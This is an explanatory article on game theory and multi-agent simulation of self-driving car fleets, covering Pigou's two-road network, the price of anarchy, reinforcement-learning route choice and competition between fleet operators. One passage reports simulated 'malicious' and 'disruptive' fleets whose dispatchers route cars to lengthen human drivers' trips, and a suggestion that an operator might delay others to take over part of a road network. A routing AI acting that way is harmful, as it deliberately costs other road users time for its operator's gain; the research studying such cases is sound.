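# Coordinating fleets of self-driving cars: traffic norms, incentives and multi-agent simulation

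## Shared roads as a game

An autonomous vehicle (AV) is a car that drives without a human at the controls. Most AVs that now carry the public are taxis, and one company runs the software in all the taxis of its brand. Such a company is a fleet operator, meaning that it controls the routing or driving software of many AVs. Its cars drive in mixed traffic, which means they share the road with human drivers. In some cities they also share it with a rival's AVs. How long each trip takes and how safe it is depend on what everyone else on the road does. Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions that depend on one another in this way, and researchers have described road traffic in roughly these terms since the 1950s.

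A fleet operator chooses each car's route. It also sets how fast the cars drive, how much room they leave to the car in front, and how small a gap they accept when merging. Between rides, it decides whether an empty car parks, circles, or drives to a district where the next passenger is likely to be. This last option, called empty repositioning, adds traffic without carrying passengers.

A human taxi driver makes all of these choices too, but only for one car, which is not enough to change a city's traffic. An operator with a fifth of the cars on a road can change the traffic there. The operator also bears some of the delay its cars cause, because it loses time when one of them holds up another. It therefore has a reason that independent drivers lack to keep its cars out of each other's way, though this gives it no reason to avoid delaying anyone else's. Geffner, Karpas and Tennenholtz (2025),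 in *When Competition Helps*, accordingly treat companies like Waymo, Zoox and Tesla as "planners", each of which routes a share of the traffic to meet its own objectives.

The cars in a fleet also drive alike because they run the same software, whereas human drivers' habits vary. A single update can change the following distance of every car in the fleet. Such a change may influence drivers outside the fleet. In the policy brief *Mixed-Autonomy Era of Transportation*, Lin, Yağan and Joe-Wong (2022) expect human drivers to match the speed of the AVs around them once there are enough AVs on the road.

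### Equilibrium and optimum

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on others rather than on the road user whose choice caused it. Congestion is the standard example on roads. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis* (Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan, 2025) describes a driver who takes a crowded freeway instead of an empty back road to save a minute or two. The extra car may delay each person behind it by only a few seconds, but it delays so many people that the total can far exceed the time the driver saved.

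The textbook model of route choice assumes that each driver wants the quickest route and knows the travel times. Drivers switch from slower routes to faster ones until no single driver can shorten the trip by changing route. In this state, called the user equilibrium, every route in use between two places takes the same time, and no unused route is quicker.

Boyles and colleagues work through an example with 7,000 cars an hour and two roads. The long road takes 20 minutes when empty and has a capacity of 4,400 cars an hour; the short one takes 10 minutes when empty and has half the capacity. Travel time on each rises slowly at first and then steeply as the road fills. At equilibrium, 3,376 cars take the long road and 3,624 take the short one, and congestion makes the trip 21.0 minutes on both.

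The system optimum is the assignment of cars to routes that minimises total travel time. In the same example, it puts roughly 4,130 cars on the long road, at 22.3 minutes each, and 2,870 on the short road, at 14.3 minutes. The average falls from 21.0 to about 19.1 minutes. But each driver on the long road could then save eight minutes by switching, and if drivers are free to choose, they will switch until the traffic returns to its original split.

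Commuters fit the two assumptions passably, since they repeat the same trip and learn its delays, but tourists fit them badly. Even some commuters stay on a detour after the closed road reopens, whereas the strict model predicts that traffic will return to exactly its old pattern. Boyles and colleagues explain this by supposing that people switch routes only when the change saves enough time to be worth the bother. Routing software with live traffic data should fit the assumptions better than a person does, if its owner sets it to find the quickest trip.

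### Pigou's two roads

Arthur Pigou, a Cambridge economist, described the simplest network with a gap between equilibrium and optimum in 1920, in the first edition of *The Economics of Welfare*. He gave no numbers. He wrote that carts left to themselves would spread over two roads until the trouble of driving was equal on both, though moving a few of them across might greatly relieve one road and hardly burden the other. McDonald (2013), in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, shows that Pigou meant the roads to illustrate a thesis about competitive industries with rising costs. The economist Frank Knight showed that the example did not support the thesis, and Pigou dropped it from later editions. Transport economists revived it in the 1950s to analyze traffic congestion, the use it is now known for.

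In the modern version, the first road takes one hour, however many cars use it. The second takes x hours, where x is the fraction of the traffic that uses it, so it takes a tenth of an hour when a tenth of the cars are on it and a full hour when all of them are.

Selfish drivers on the first road will switch to the second as long as x is below 1, because the second road is quicker. They stop switching only when all the traffic is on the second road. The average travel time is then 1, the same for every driver, and nobody is better off than if only the first road existed.

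The optimum is the split that minimizes the total time of all drivers. A fraction 1 − x spends 1 each and a fraction x spends x each, so the total is (1 − x) + x², which is smallest at x = 1/2. Half of the drivers then spend 1 and the other half spend 1/2, for an average of 0.75.

The even split is best because moving a car to the other road would not reduce total travel time. A car on the first road spends 1 and does not delay the others. A car on the second road adds x to the others' total travel time, because it lengthens the trip of each of the x cars already there. When traffic is evenly split, a car on the second road spends 1/2 itself and adds 1/2 to the others' travel time, which together equal the 1 it would spend on the first road. When every car takes the second road, the same sum is 2. Drivers consider only their own travel time, which is half of the sum, but a toll can make them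 account for the other half.

The price of anarchy is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest achievable total cost. In Pigou's network it is 1 divided by 0.75, or 4/3. The definition uses the worst equilibrium because some games have several. According to *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019), the computer scientists Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed the ratio in 1999, and Papadimitriou named it in 2001.

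Pigou's network is as bad as any in which travel time on every road grows linearly with the number of cars. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that total travel time under selfish routing in such networks is at most 4/3 of the minimum possible, whatever the map and however heavy the traffic. Without the linear condition, the ratio can be arbitrarily large. Suppose that travel time on the second road is x raised to a high power, where x is the share of drivers using it, so that the road flows freely until it is almost full and then clogs. Selfish drivers still all take it and each have a travel time of 1, yet diverting a small share of them would cut the travel time of the rest to almost zero. Even for such roads, Roughgarden and Tardos proved that total travel time under selfish routing is no greater than it would be for twice as much traffic under the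 best possible routing.

These are worst cases. Boyles and colleagues report that in network models of real cities, including Chicago and Istanbul, the gap between equilibrium and optimum is typically a few percent of total travel time. This is some reason to doubt promises that coordinated fleets will abolish congestion, though a few percent of all driving time in a city is still many hours, and the gap on a particular road can be much wider. The city figures come from calculations, not from a citywide trial of the optimum.

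The theory so far also assumes that each driver is a negligible part of the traffic, which is not true of a fleet operator. A company that owned every car in Pigou's network would choose the even split unprompted, because it would bear all the delay. When several companies share the network, they again have an incentive to overload the fast road, as Geffner and colleagues show.

### Dilemmas, standoffs and faults

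A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off when everyone does. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version that Boyles and colleagues use, two thieves each get one year in jail if both keep silent and fourteen if each testifies against the other. Whatever one thief does, the other serves one year less by testifying, so both testify.

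In driving, the example is everyone taking the fast road. Pigou's network is a borderline case, because the drivers whom the optimum sends down the slow road still spend 1 and are no better off that day (they would be better off over time if the drivers took turns). The mathematician Dietrich Braess devised a network that fits the definition fully. In the textbook's version, six cars split evenly over two routes and each needs 83 minutes. Then the city builds a shortcut between the routes. The first driver to try it gets through in 81 minutes, but the three drivers on one of the old routes now need 93. Another driver switches to save time, and the traffic settles with all six at 92 minutes. They could all get back to 83 by agreeing to ignore the shortcut, but any one of them would gain by breaking the agreement.

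Two cars meet where parked vehicles leave room for only one, and each stops to let the other through. This is a coordination problem: the parties want compatible choices, and several compatible sets of choices exist. Here there are two, since either car can go first. Boyles and colleagues give the example of a separated couple in a town with two bars, who are both content if they pick different bars and both miserable if they pick the same one. In such a game, neither party gains when they fail to coordinate. Each driver may mildly prefer to go first, but either order is better for both than waiting. If that preference becomes strong, the situation starts to become a conflict. The drivers lack a shared expectation about who moves, which a convention can supply.

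A correlated fault is different again, because no car is waiting for another. If a faulty update makes every car in a fleet stop in its lane at the same minute, each would have stopped even on an empty road, though the row of stationary cars might look like a longer version of the standoff between the parked vehicles. If each of a thousand human drivers has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stalling in a given hour, about one car stalls per hour and traffic flows around it. A thousand cars with the same software and the same average failure rate may run without trouble for 999 hours and then all stop in the next one. AVs have already stalled in groups on public streets.

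Social dilemmas and coordination problems are failures of interaction, but correlated faults are not, even if the stopped cars delay everybody behind them. Only social dilemmas involve a conflict between the parties' incentives and the common good. These differences determine which remedies can work. A toll can move drivers off Pigou's fast road, but it can't fix a bad update. A rule about who goes first frees the two cars that are yielding to each other. It wouldn't help on the fast road, because every driver there already predicts the others correctly and still has an incentive to take that road.

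### Simulated traffic and learning agents

A model with two roads and a formula leaves out nearly all of a driver's steering, braking and accelerating. To study merging, braking or a whole fleet's behaviour over a day, researchers mostly use multi-agent simulation. This is a computer program with a road layout and many simulated vehicles, called agents, each with its own rule for how to act in a given situation. The program advances in small time steps. At each step, every agent receives some information about its surroundings and uses its rule to choose an action, and the program then calculates where all the cars end up. At the end, the researcher measures travel times, queues or collisions. The researcher can then change one rule and run the program again to see what that rule contributes, without putting anyone at risk.

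Some researchers write the rules by hand. Others let the agents learn them through reinforcement learning. An agent starts by acting more or less at random and receives a number, called the reward, after its actions. The training procedure then adjusts the agent so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. Over many thousands of attempts, the agent can learn a workable way of driving that no engineer wrote down. Designers influence the result largely through the reward. An agent rewarded only for its own speed will learn to drive fast, and will learn to be courteous only where that helps it go faster.

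Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents at once, each improving its behaviour while the others also learn. Lin and colleagues used this method in a traffic simulation. They divided the road network into stretches, tracked the flow of cars between them, and treated the AVs in each area as a small fleet that chose routes and speeds. The simulated human drivers behaved selfishly, while the fleets trained to keep average travel time low for all vehicles, including human-driven ones. This is a reasonable way to find out what AVs could do for traffic, but it leaves out the social dilemma by assuming that companies would want their cars to pursue that goal.

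When agents learn together, a change in one agent's behaviour changes the situation for the others, and what they had learned may no longer be right. In the penny game that Boyles and colleagues describe, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. If the first player favours heads, the second learns to show tails, the first then switches to tails, and the cycle never ends. Simulated drivers can fall into the same kind of cycle, so a researcher who stops the training at an arbitrary moment may mistake a passing phase for a stable result.

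A simulation can only show what would happen if cars and people behaved as programmed. Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving*, reviewed about 400 publications on vehicles that share information and plan together, and found that researchers still evaluate such systems mostly in simulation, on curated benchmarks and with offline tests. Much of what the field claims about coordination between AVs has not yet been tested in road trials.

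## One fleet choosing routes among human drivers

A company that owned every car on the road would bear all the delay it caused, but when an operator owns only a tenth of them, most of the delay falls on human drivers. When the fleet crowds one road, some of those drivers switch to another, and the travel times the operator planned around are no longer accurate. Research on what happens next consists mostly of simulations of hundreds of commuting days and proofs about very small networks.

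### How a commuting simulation works

Psarou (2026), in *Optimizing Urban Route Choice for Autonomous Vehicles using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describes RouteRL, a program for simulating route choice in mixed traffic. Each training episode is one commuting day. Drivers choose their routes in the order they set out. RouteRL passes these choices to SUMO, a traffic simulator that moves each car individually through the streets and calculates how long each trip took.

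At first all the drivers are human. Each simulated driver keeps an estimate of how long every route takes and updates the estimate for the chosen route after each trip. *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers* (Jamróz, Akman and colleagues, 2025) uses a common version of this rule (CAVs are connected and autonomous vehicles). The new estimate is 80 percent the old estimate and 20 percent today's travel time, so a driver who expected 20 minutes and needed 30 will expect 22 next time. Estimates for other routes stay the same, so a driver who once met a bad jam on a route may avoid it long after the jam has cleared, though in this model everyone also picks a route at random on one day in ten.

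Once the choices have settled, the researcher replaces some of the human drivers with AVs. Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025), for instance, replaced a third of the drivers on a city network. The AVs then learn by MARL, usually with a higher reward for a shorter trip.

In the simplest experiments, the same people make the same trip at the same minute every day, so a faster road attracts no extra trips and nobody leaves early to avoid a jam. Often the human drivers also stop learning when the AVs start, and keep to their old routes however slow they become. This makes the AVs' task easier, because less changes around them. But with the human drivers' routes fixed, an experiment can only show how much time they lose at first, not how much they would recover by changing routes or whether those changes would disrupt the AVs' route choices again.

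### Ten cars learning at once

In *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) tested learning AVs on a very small network. Twenty-two drivers choose between a shorter and a longer route. The routes cross, and cars on the shorter one have to give way at the crossing.

The network has two equilibria. If everyone takes the shorter route, there is nobody to give way to, and the average trip takes 53.1 seconds. If everyone takes the longer route, the average is 65.9 seconds, but a driver who switches to the shorter route alone has to wait at the crossing for the stream of cars with priority, so no one has a reason to switch. All 22 would prefer the first equilibrium, and nobody could gain by leaving it, which makes this a coordination problem rather than a social dilemma. Because the AVs' incentives already favor the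 better equilibrium, any failure to reach it is due to how they learn.

A single AV choosing between two routes among 21 human drivers with fixed habits soon finds the better one for itself. Each route's travel time stays about the same from day to day, so the car only has to try both and compare.

With ten AVs, the time on the shorter route depends on what the other nine do, and they are experimenting too. If each still picks a route by coin toss, all ten take the shorter route on only about one day in a thousand. If each later nearly settles on the shorter route and takes the longer one on just one day in ten, at least one of the ten is still on the longer route on about 65 days out of 100, and cars on the shorter route may have to wait for it. An AV on the shorter route therefore records good times on some days and bad times on others, for reasons unconnected with its own choice, and may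 learn the wrong lesson from them. The twelve remaining human drivers also lose time while the AVs experiment.

Psarou and colleagues tried seven standard algorithms. In some, each car learns only from its own trips, while in others, such as MAPPO and QMIX, the cars pool information during training. The researchers followed training for up to 8,000 simulated days, or about 22 years of daily trips. They report that some algorithms never found the best solution and others took the equivalent of several years of commuting to find it.

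A company would have little reason to train ten cars this way on two routes. The cars are interchangeable, so there are only eleven ways to divide them, and a dispatcher could try each for a day and keep the best. The experiment is a better model of ten private owners whose cars learn separately. But trying every division soon becomes impractical as the network grows. Ten cars and five routes already allow 1,001 divisions, and a real fleet has many cars with different destinations.

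A company could also train the software in a simulator and put only the finished version on the road, so commuters would never see the failed attempts. Psarou and colleagues reply that one can't rely entirely on simulated training. If real drivers respond to the fleet differently from simulated ones, the cars will still have to do some of their learning in traffic.

The results get worse when conditions are no longer frozen. Psarou reports that when departure times vary from day to day and human drivers keep adapting, the AVs fail to converge on the best solution even on the small network, after extensive training. They also failed to converge on the road network of Ingolstadt, a German city, where travel times kept fluctuating. On the Saint-Arnoult network, from a later set of test cases called URB, total travel time fell for both the AVs and the whole system when each AV's reward counted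 the delay it imposed on others as well as its own travel time.

These failures occurred with particular algorithms and a particular amount of training, and a better algorithm might succeed. But they are evidence against assuming that a fleet of learning cars will find good routes by itself just because such routes exist.

### A fleet with a dispatcher

Jamróz and colleagues leave out the difficulty of learning. In their model, a dispatcher assigns every car in the fleet to a route each morning. The dispatcher knows exactly how traffic affects travel time and predicts without error how many human drivers will take each route that day. The model therefore isolates the effect of the goal that the company gives the dispatcher.

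A thousand cars have to cross a river by one of two routes. Route A takes 5 minutes when empty and has a capacity of 500 cars; route B takes 15 minutes when empty and has a capacity of 800. Travel time is t × (1 + (q/Q)²), where t is the time on the empty road, q is the number of cars on it and Q is its capacity. A road at capacity takes twice as long as an empty one, and route A would take 25 minutes if all thousand cars used it.

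The human drivers weigh personal taste as well as travel time. Each has a fixed preference for or against each route, measured in minutes and drawn at random with a standard deviation of about 6.4 minutes, so a driver who much prefers B will take it even when A is somewhat faster. After 200 days of human driving, fleet cars replace a share of the drivers, and the simulation runs for another 200 days. Jamróz and colleagues then compare the last 100 days with the 100 days before the change.

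A selfish fleet minimizes the total travel time of its own cars, and a social fleet minimizes the total for all cars. Solving the model's equations directly, under the simplifying assumption that human drivers know both travel times and never experiment, gives the following averages in minutes. They are approximate, and the simulated drivers would not match them exactly because they have to learn the times.

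| Fleet | Fleet cars | Human drivers | All cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| Selfish, 10% of cars | 14.3 | 15.4 | 15.3 |
| Selfish, 50% of cars | 15.2 | 14.8 | 15.0 |
| Social, 10% of cars | 18.0 | 14.6 | 15.0 |
| Social, 50% of cars | 16.1 | 13.5 | 14.8 |

Before the fleet arrives, about 670 drivers take A, which takes 14.0 minutes, and 330 take B, which takes 17.5. The small selfish fleet sends all its cars down A. Its passengers save most of a minute compared with the drivers they replaced, while each human driver loses about a quarter of a minute. Because there are nine times as many human drivers as fleet passengers, the average travel time over all cars goes up.

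The dispatcher accounts for the delay its cars cause one another. Moving the last of the hundred cars from B to A saves its passenger about 3 minutes and delays the other 99 by a total of about 2.7 minutes, so the move is only just worthwhile for the fleet. It also delays the human drivers on A by a total of about 16 minutes and saves those on B about 5, but the selfish fleet's calculation leaves out both effects.

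As the fleet grows, its cars delay each other more, so the dispatcher starts to send some of them down B. In the simulations of Jamróz and colleagues, once the fleet has more than about a quarter of the cars, the human drivers have shorter trips than they had before the fleet came, and shorter trips than the fleet's own passengers, because the fleet leaves them more room on the fast road. The paper is less clear on whether a large selfish fleet still has shorter trips than the human drivers it replaced. According to its results section, this advantage disappears at larger shares, but according to its discussion, the fleet remains ahead. By the equations above, a fleet with half the cars has roughly the same trip times as the drivers it replaced, and one with all the cars averages 14.8 minutes, which is the system optimum.

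Travel times are unequal at that optimum. About 600 cars take A, at 12.1 minutes, and the other 400 take B, at 18.8 minutes. A company can share the slower trips among its customers by sending each one down B on some days and not on others, provided that the same customers come back.

### Other goals

Under the social goal, a small fleet does the opposite and sends all its cars down B. If the fleet makes up a tenth of the traffic, its trips take 18.0 minutes, up from an average of 15.2, and everyone else saves about half a minute. The city gains, but a taxi company that did this would offer slower rides than its passengers could get by driving themselves. When the social fleet makes up half of the traffic, it brings the whole system to its optimum, but its own passengers are still about a minute worse off than before.

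Jamróz and colleagues also tested an altruistic fleet, which minimizes human drivers' travel time and ignores its own. It packs its cars onto one route to leave the other free. When the fleet is large, this wastes so much of its passengers' time that the system ends up far from the optimum.

A malicious fleet tries to make the human drivers' trips as long as possible. Delay grows faster as a road fills, so the most harmful plan on any given day is to put every car on the same route. A small malicious fleet uses route A, as a small selfish one does, so a city could not tell the two apart from their routes alone. When the fleet is large, the human drivers move away from the crowded route, but they adjust slowly, and the dispatcher reacts at once and can follow them. Traffic then swings back and forth between the routes, and trips get longer for everybody, including the fleet's passengers. A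 milder variant, called disruptive, also tries to save its own cars time, but gives nine times as much weight to delaying the human drivers. On average it divides its cars between the routes much as the malicious fleet does.

Jamróz and colleagues suggest that a taxi company might delay other vehicles to drive them out of part of the network and control it later. *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* (Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling, 2025) studies the related case of operators that choose routes to win customers.

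### Why varied drivers are easier to exploit

The small selfish fleet gains because A is already 3.5 minutes faster than B. The gap exists because some human drivers prefer B even though it is slower. If every driver cared only about time, they would move to A until both routes took the same time. In this model, that happens with 755 cars on A, when both trips take 16.4 minutes. A small fleet could then gain nothing, because whichever route it chose, human drivers would switch until the times were equal again.

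The simulations support this. Jamróz and colleagues varied how much drivers' personal preferences differed, from almost not at all to so much that their choices looked random. The more the preferences differed, the more a small selfish fleet gained, and human drivers tended to lose slightly. When drivers all had similar preferences and focused on travel time, and the selfish fleet was large, both groups gained, and the human drivers gained most.

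The drivers' varied tastes also helped everybody in the first place. Without a fleet, the average trip takes 15.2 minutes with varied tastes and 16.4 without them, because those who like the slow road relieve the fast one. The selfish fleet uses up part of this relief. (The comparison counts only minutes. A passenger who took B because it was the prettier drive counts as better off when the fleet takes her along A.)

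The results also depend on how busy the roads are. The default level of traffic is 77 percent of the two routes' combined capacity. In lighter traffic, the selfish fleet gained considerably at the human drivers' expense, and the drivers lost more as the fleet grew. In very heavy traffic, belonging to the fleet made almost no difference to a car's travel time.

An earlier version of the work, *Social impact of CAVs* (Jamróz, Akman and colleagues, 2024), repeated the main experiment ten times and found statistically significant differences (p < 0.001), which rules out luck in the random draws. The larger doubt, which repeating the experiment can't settle, is whether real drivers resemble the simulated ones. The simulated drivers know only the routes they have taken, whereas many real drivers have a phone that shows the delay on both routes. Drivers with live travel times should behave more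 like the time-minded drivers, whom a small fleet can't exploit.

Jamróz and colleagues concede that better information may help human drivers, but they expect the effects to be stronger in a real city than in their model because a city's additional routes, more erratic traffic and more varied people give a dispatcher more to exploit. This is plausible if the dispatcher can model the city as well as theirs models two roads. The learning AVs in Ingolstadt also had more routes to choose from, but they did not settle on good ones. A real operator would be between these two cases, with good data and central control but no formula for the delay on each street.

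### When the two kinds of car take up different amounts of road

So far this section has assumed that an AV delays others exactly as much as a human-driven car does, but that may not hold for long. If AVs react faster than people, they can drive closer together, in groups called platoons, and more of them fit on the same road. In some places they might instead need more room than human drivers, for example to keep pedestrians safe on a neighbourhood street.

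With one kind of car and travel times that grow linearly with traffic, Roughgarden and Tardos proved that total travel time under selfish routing is at most 4/3 of the optimum. *Routing for Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (Lazar, Coogan and Pedarsani, 2018) shows that with two kinds of car that differ in this way, this ratio, called the price of anarchy, has no upper limit, even when travel times are linear.

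Their first example is much like Pigou's. One road always takes 1 unit of time. The other takes ζx, where x is the flow of human-driven cars on it and ζ (zeta) is a number of at least 1 that the modeller chooses. AVs on the second road cause no delay, because x includes only human-driven cars. There is 1 unit of AV traffic and 1/ζ units of human-driven traffic, so if ζ is 9, there are nine AVs for every human driver.

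The best arrangement puts the human drivers on the first road and the AVs on the second. The human drivers spend 1 unit of time each, for a total of 1/ζ. The AVs' travel time is zero because no human-driven cars slow them down, so the total for everyone is also 1/ζ.

Now let each car choose for itself. As long as some human drivers are on the first road, the second is faster, and they switch to it. When all of them have done so, x is 1/ζ and the second road takes ζ × 1/ζ = 1, the same as the first, so that nobody can save time by going back. Every car, human-driven or not, now spends 1 unit of time. The total is 1/ζ + 1. Dividing by the optimum gives

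(1/ζ + 1) ÷ (1/ζ) = 1 + ζ.

With ζ = 9 the price of anarchy is 10, and with ζ = 99 it is 100. The human drivers gain nothing by switching, since they spend 1 unit of time on either road, but they slow the second road for the AVs. The price of anarchy can be this large because a few human-driven cars delay a much larger number of AVs, and ζ sets how much larger. In Pigou's network the same cars cause and suffer the delay, which limits the price of anarchy.

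Every car takes up some space, so Lazar and colleagues restore a bound by limiting how much the two kinds of car can differ in the space they need. They define the degree of asymmetry, k, as the largest ratio, on any road in the network, between the space one kind takes up at normal speed and the space the other takes up. If human-driven cars need 30 metres each and AVs need 15, k is 2. They suggest that a realistic k lies between 1 and 4.

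The bound also depends on how steeply delay rises with traffic. Lazar and colleagues let it rise with a power σ (sigma) of the traffic relative to the road's capacity, where σ = 1 is the linear case. They prove that total travel time under selfish routing is then at most

k^σ / (1 − ξ)

times the optimum, where ξ = σ(σ + 1)^(−(σ+1)/σ). In the linear case ξ is 1/4 and the bound is 4k/3, which becomes the old 4/3 when k is 1 and the two kinds of car are alike. A second bound, 1/(1 − kξ), applies when kξ is below 1 and is better when the asymmetry is small. For linear roads with k = 2, the first bound is 8/3 and the second is 2.

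Under these conditions, one of their examples has a price of anarchy of exactly 2, so the second bound can't be improved. Two roads connect the same places, with equal amounts of human-driven and AV traffic. On the first road, a human-driven car takes up k times as much space as an AV, and on the second the ratio is reversed. If each kind of car uses the road where it takes up less space, every trip takes 1 unit of time. If each uses the other road, every trip takes k^σ, and nobody can do better by switching alone. Both arrangements are equilibria, so this is another coordination problem, and the price of anarchy is high because it is defined by the worse equilibrium.

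The guarantee weakens quickly on roads where travel time rises more steeply with traffic. Traffic engineers typically set σ at 4. With k = 2, the example's price of anarchy is then 16, and the bound is about 34. Knowing only that selfish routing is at most about 34 times as slow as the best routing would not help a planner much. A more useful guarantee compares selfish routing with the best routing of a larger number of cars. For σ = 4 and k = 3, selfish routing takes no more total time than the best possible routing of about 2.61 times as many cars of each kind.

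These are worst cases, and the examples that reach them include roads that take no time to travel when empty. Lazar and colleagues also give a milder example, in which both kinds of car need some space and human-driven cars always need more. Its price of anarchy is 1.8 when k is 4 and the roads are linear. The proofs assume that AVs and human-driven cars follow each other in random order and that traffic on one road does not slow traffic on another. They cover two technologies, one in which an AV can follow any car closely and one in which it can follow only another AV closely. No one has measured how far a real city's mixed traffic is from its optimum in this sense. The few percent that Boyles and colleagues report for ordinary traffic does not apply to mixed traffic, because it comes from models with one kind of car.

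The AVs in these proofs each choose their own route, as privately owned cars would. Putting them under one dispatcher would not help in the first example, because the AVs are already on the right road and cause no delay, and the trip gets faster only if human drivers leave. In the example with two equilibria, a dispatcher could help. With k = 2 and linear roads, every trip takes 2 units of time in the worse equilibrium. If the fleet moves all its cars onto the road where they take up less space, their trips will take 3 units at first, because the human drivers are still there. But this empties the other road, and once the human drivers have moved to it, every trip takes 1 unit.

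## Several fleets competing for roads and passengers

When a city has one fleet, every other driver on the road controls a single car. If a rival company arrives, each fleet's dispatcher has to plan around another that can also move hundreds of cars at once. The companies compete for road space and may also compete for passengers.

### From one fleet to many

Pigou's two-road network is the simplest setting for studying how fleets compete for road space. The slow road always takes one hour, and the fast road takes x hours when a fraction x of the traffic is on it. Suppose n equal-sized companies own all the cars. Each company minimizes the total travel time of its own cars, and passengers accept whichever road it chooses.

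Let y be the traffic that one company puts on the fast road, as a fraction of all traffic. The company has 1/n of the traffic altogether, so its cars spend a total of

(1/n − y) × 1 + y × x

hours. If it moves one more car from the slow road to the fast one, that car's trip falls from 1 hour to x, but the company's other cars on the fast road lose y between them. The company keeps moving cars until x + y = 1, when the gain and the loss cancel out. Every company does the same, so x is n times y. Together the two equations give y = 1/(n + 1) and

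x = n/(n + 1).

The average trip takes (1 − x) + x² hours, which comes to 1 − n/(n + 1)².

| Equal fleets | Share of cars on the fast road | Average trip (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0.778 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 0.8125 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 10/11 | 0.917 |
| Independent drivers | all | 1 |

When two equal companies share the roads, each counts only half of the delay its cars cause, and when ten do, each counts only a tenth. So if the companies choose their routes only once, trips get longer as the number of companies grows. But going from one company to two adds less than two minutes to the average trip, and even with ten companies, trips are shorter than with independent drivers.

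Pigou's network is a full social dilemma for companies, since each can spread the slow trips among all its passengers, but only a borderline one for independent drivers. If two companies both split their cars evenly between the roads, their passengers average 0.75 hours. If one of them then sends two thirds of its cars down the fast road, its passengers average 0.72 hours and the rival's average 0.79. If the rival does the same, it recovers a little, and both average 0.78.

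Real companies will differ in size. Geffner and colleagues show that in equilibrium each company puts an amount 1 − x on the fast road, where x is the share of all traffic using that road, or all its cars if it has fewer than that. Suppose one company has 60 percent of the traffic and two others have 20 percent each. The small companies send all their cars down the fast road, and the large one sends half. The fast road then takes 0.7 hours, but the large company's passengers average 0.85 hours because half of them take the slow road. The large company holds back because sending more cars down the fast road would delay its own passengers already there, and its rivals use the space it leaves.

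Passengers who want short trips should therefore prefer the smaller company. *Fighting for Routes* (2023) extends the model to let travellers choose their company, and they keep switching until all the companies are the same size. This equal split gives the longest average trip of any division of the traffic. The average is 0.8125 hours with three equal companies, compared with 0.79 hours in the 60-20-20 market.

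The same paper gives a formula for roads where delay rises more steeply. If travel time on the fast road grows with the fourth power of traffic, total travel time is about 6 percent above the optimum with two equal companies, 16 percent with three, and 115 percent with independent drivers. So a few large fleets would still keep most of the benefit of central planning. The paper presents these figures as worst cases for any road network, citing a theorem about drivers who are each a negligible part of the traffic. It does not prove that the theorem also holds for large companies, so the figures are most reliable for Pigou's network.

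*Fighting for Routes* also tested whether learning agents would reach these equilibria. One, two or three agents each controlled an equal share of the traffic on a version of Braess's network, and each was trained by reinforcement learning to shorten its own cars' trips. With linear delays, the lowest possible travel time over 100 rounds was 150 and the highest was 200. The theory predicts about 156 for two agents and 162.5 for three, and the trained agents came close. The ten cars that Psarou and colleagues trained often failed to find an equilibrium that was in everyone's interest. The agents in *Fighting for Routes* learned successfully, but their conflicting goals still kept travel times above the optimum.

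### Why a monopoly is not the obvious answer

A monopolist that sets fares can make money from congestion. The model above leaves out fares, so its figures don't establish that a city would do best to give all its traffic to one company. *Congestion and incentives in the age of driverless fleets* (Boffa, Fedele and Iozzi, 2023) models a road with two identical lanes (or two routes) and a single fleet. Travellers differ in how much they mind delay, and those who mind it most also value the trip most. A ride-hailing company with human drivers can't easily dictate their routes, so both lanes fill equally. An AV fleet can crowd one lane, keep the other clear, and charge more for the clear one.

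Some separation is useful because it puts people in a hurry in the faster lane, but the monopolist separates travellers too much. In the simplest case, everyone travels with the fleet, and travellers' dislike of delay is spread evenly from zero to a maximum. Let s be the share of travellers in the slow lane. The passenger who is just willing to pay for the fast lane will pay an extra g × s × (2s − 1), where g measures how much people in general dislike congestion. A share 1 − s pays this premium, so the extra revenue is g × s(1 − s)(2s − 1), which is highest when s is about 0.79. The total cost of delay, weighted by how much each person minds it, is lowest when s is about 0.61. Compared with an even split, the best arrangement cuts that cost by about 6 percent, while the monopolist's choice raises it by about 14 percent.

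In this case, passengers and company combined would be better off with the human-driven fleet, even though it can't sort anyone. Boffa and colleagues find that if fares are high enough to keep some people at home, the human-driven monopolist turns away at least as many travellers as the automated one, so automation can then either help or harm. A small AV fleet can't sort its passengers profitably, because independent drivers move into the clearer lane until the two are equally congested.

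The main model has no rival fleet, so we can't use it to estimate how far a competitor would push down the price of the fast lane. It does show that shorter average trips don't necessarily mean better service when passengers value time differently.

### Cooperation under threat of punishment

Companies that share the same roads every day can make today's routes depend on what their rivals did yesterday. Geffner and colleagues ask whether this could keep several companies at the optimum without an enforceable agreement. They look for a plan that meets four conditions:

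- Individual rationality: no group of passengers can gain by overriding the routes their company gives them.
- Resilience to competition: no company can gain by departing from the plan while the others follow it.
- Optimality: traffic always returns to the optimum, whatever has happened before.
- No collective punishments: no company ever routes its cars in a way that needlessly hurts every company, itself included.

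The ban on collective punishments rules out some crude threats, such as an agreement to send every car down the fast road for five days whenever a company cheats. Each company would hurt itself by punishing the cheat, and would do so only because the others would punish it for refusing. With two companies this becomes absurd, because A would have to punish B to avoid being punished by B for not doing so.

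The plan that Geffner and colleagues propose for Pigou's network avoids this by using the one-day equilibrium as the punishment:

1. Every day, each company sends half its cars down each road and rotates them, so that every passenger gets the fast road half the time. The average trip takes 0.75 hours.
2. If too much traffic appears on the fast road, all the companies switch to the one-day equilibrium, which puts a fraction F of the traffic there. For equal companies, F is n/(n + 1).
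3. They keep this up for N + 1 days, where N is the smallest whole number that makes N × (F − 3/4) greater than 1/2. Another violation during this time adds more days.
4. They then go back to the even split.

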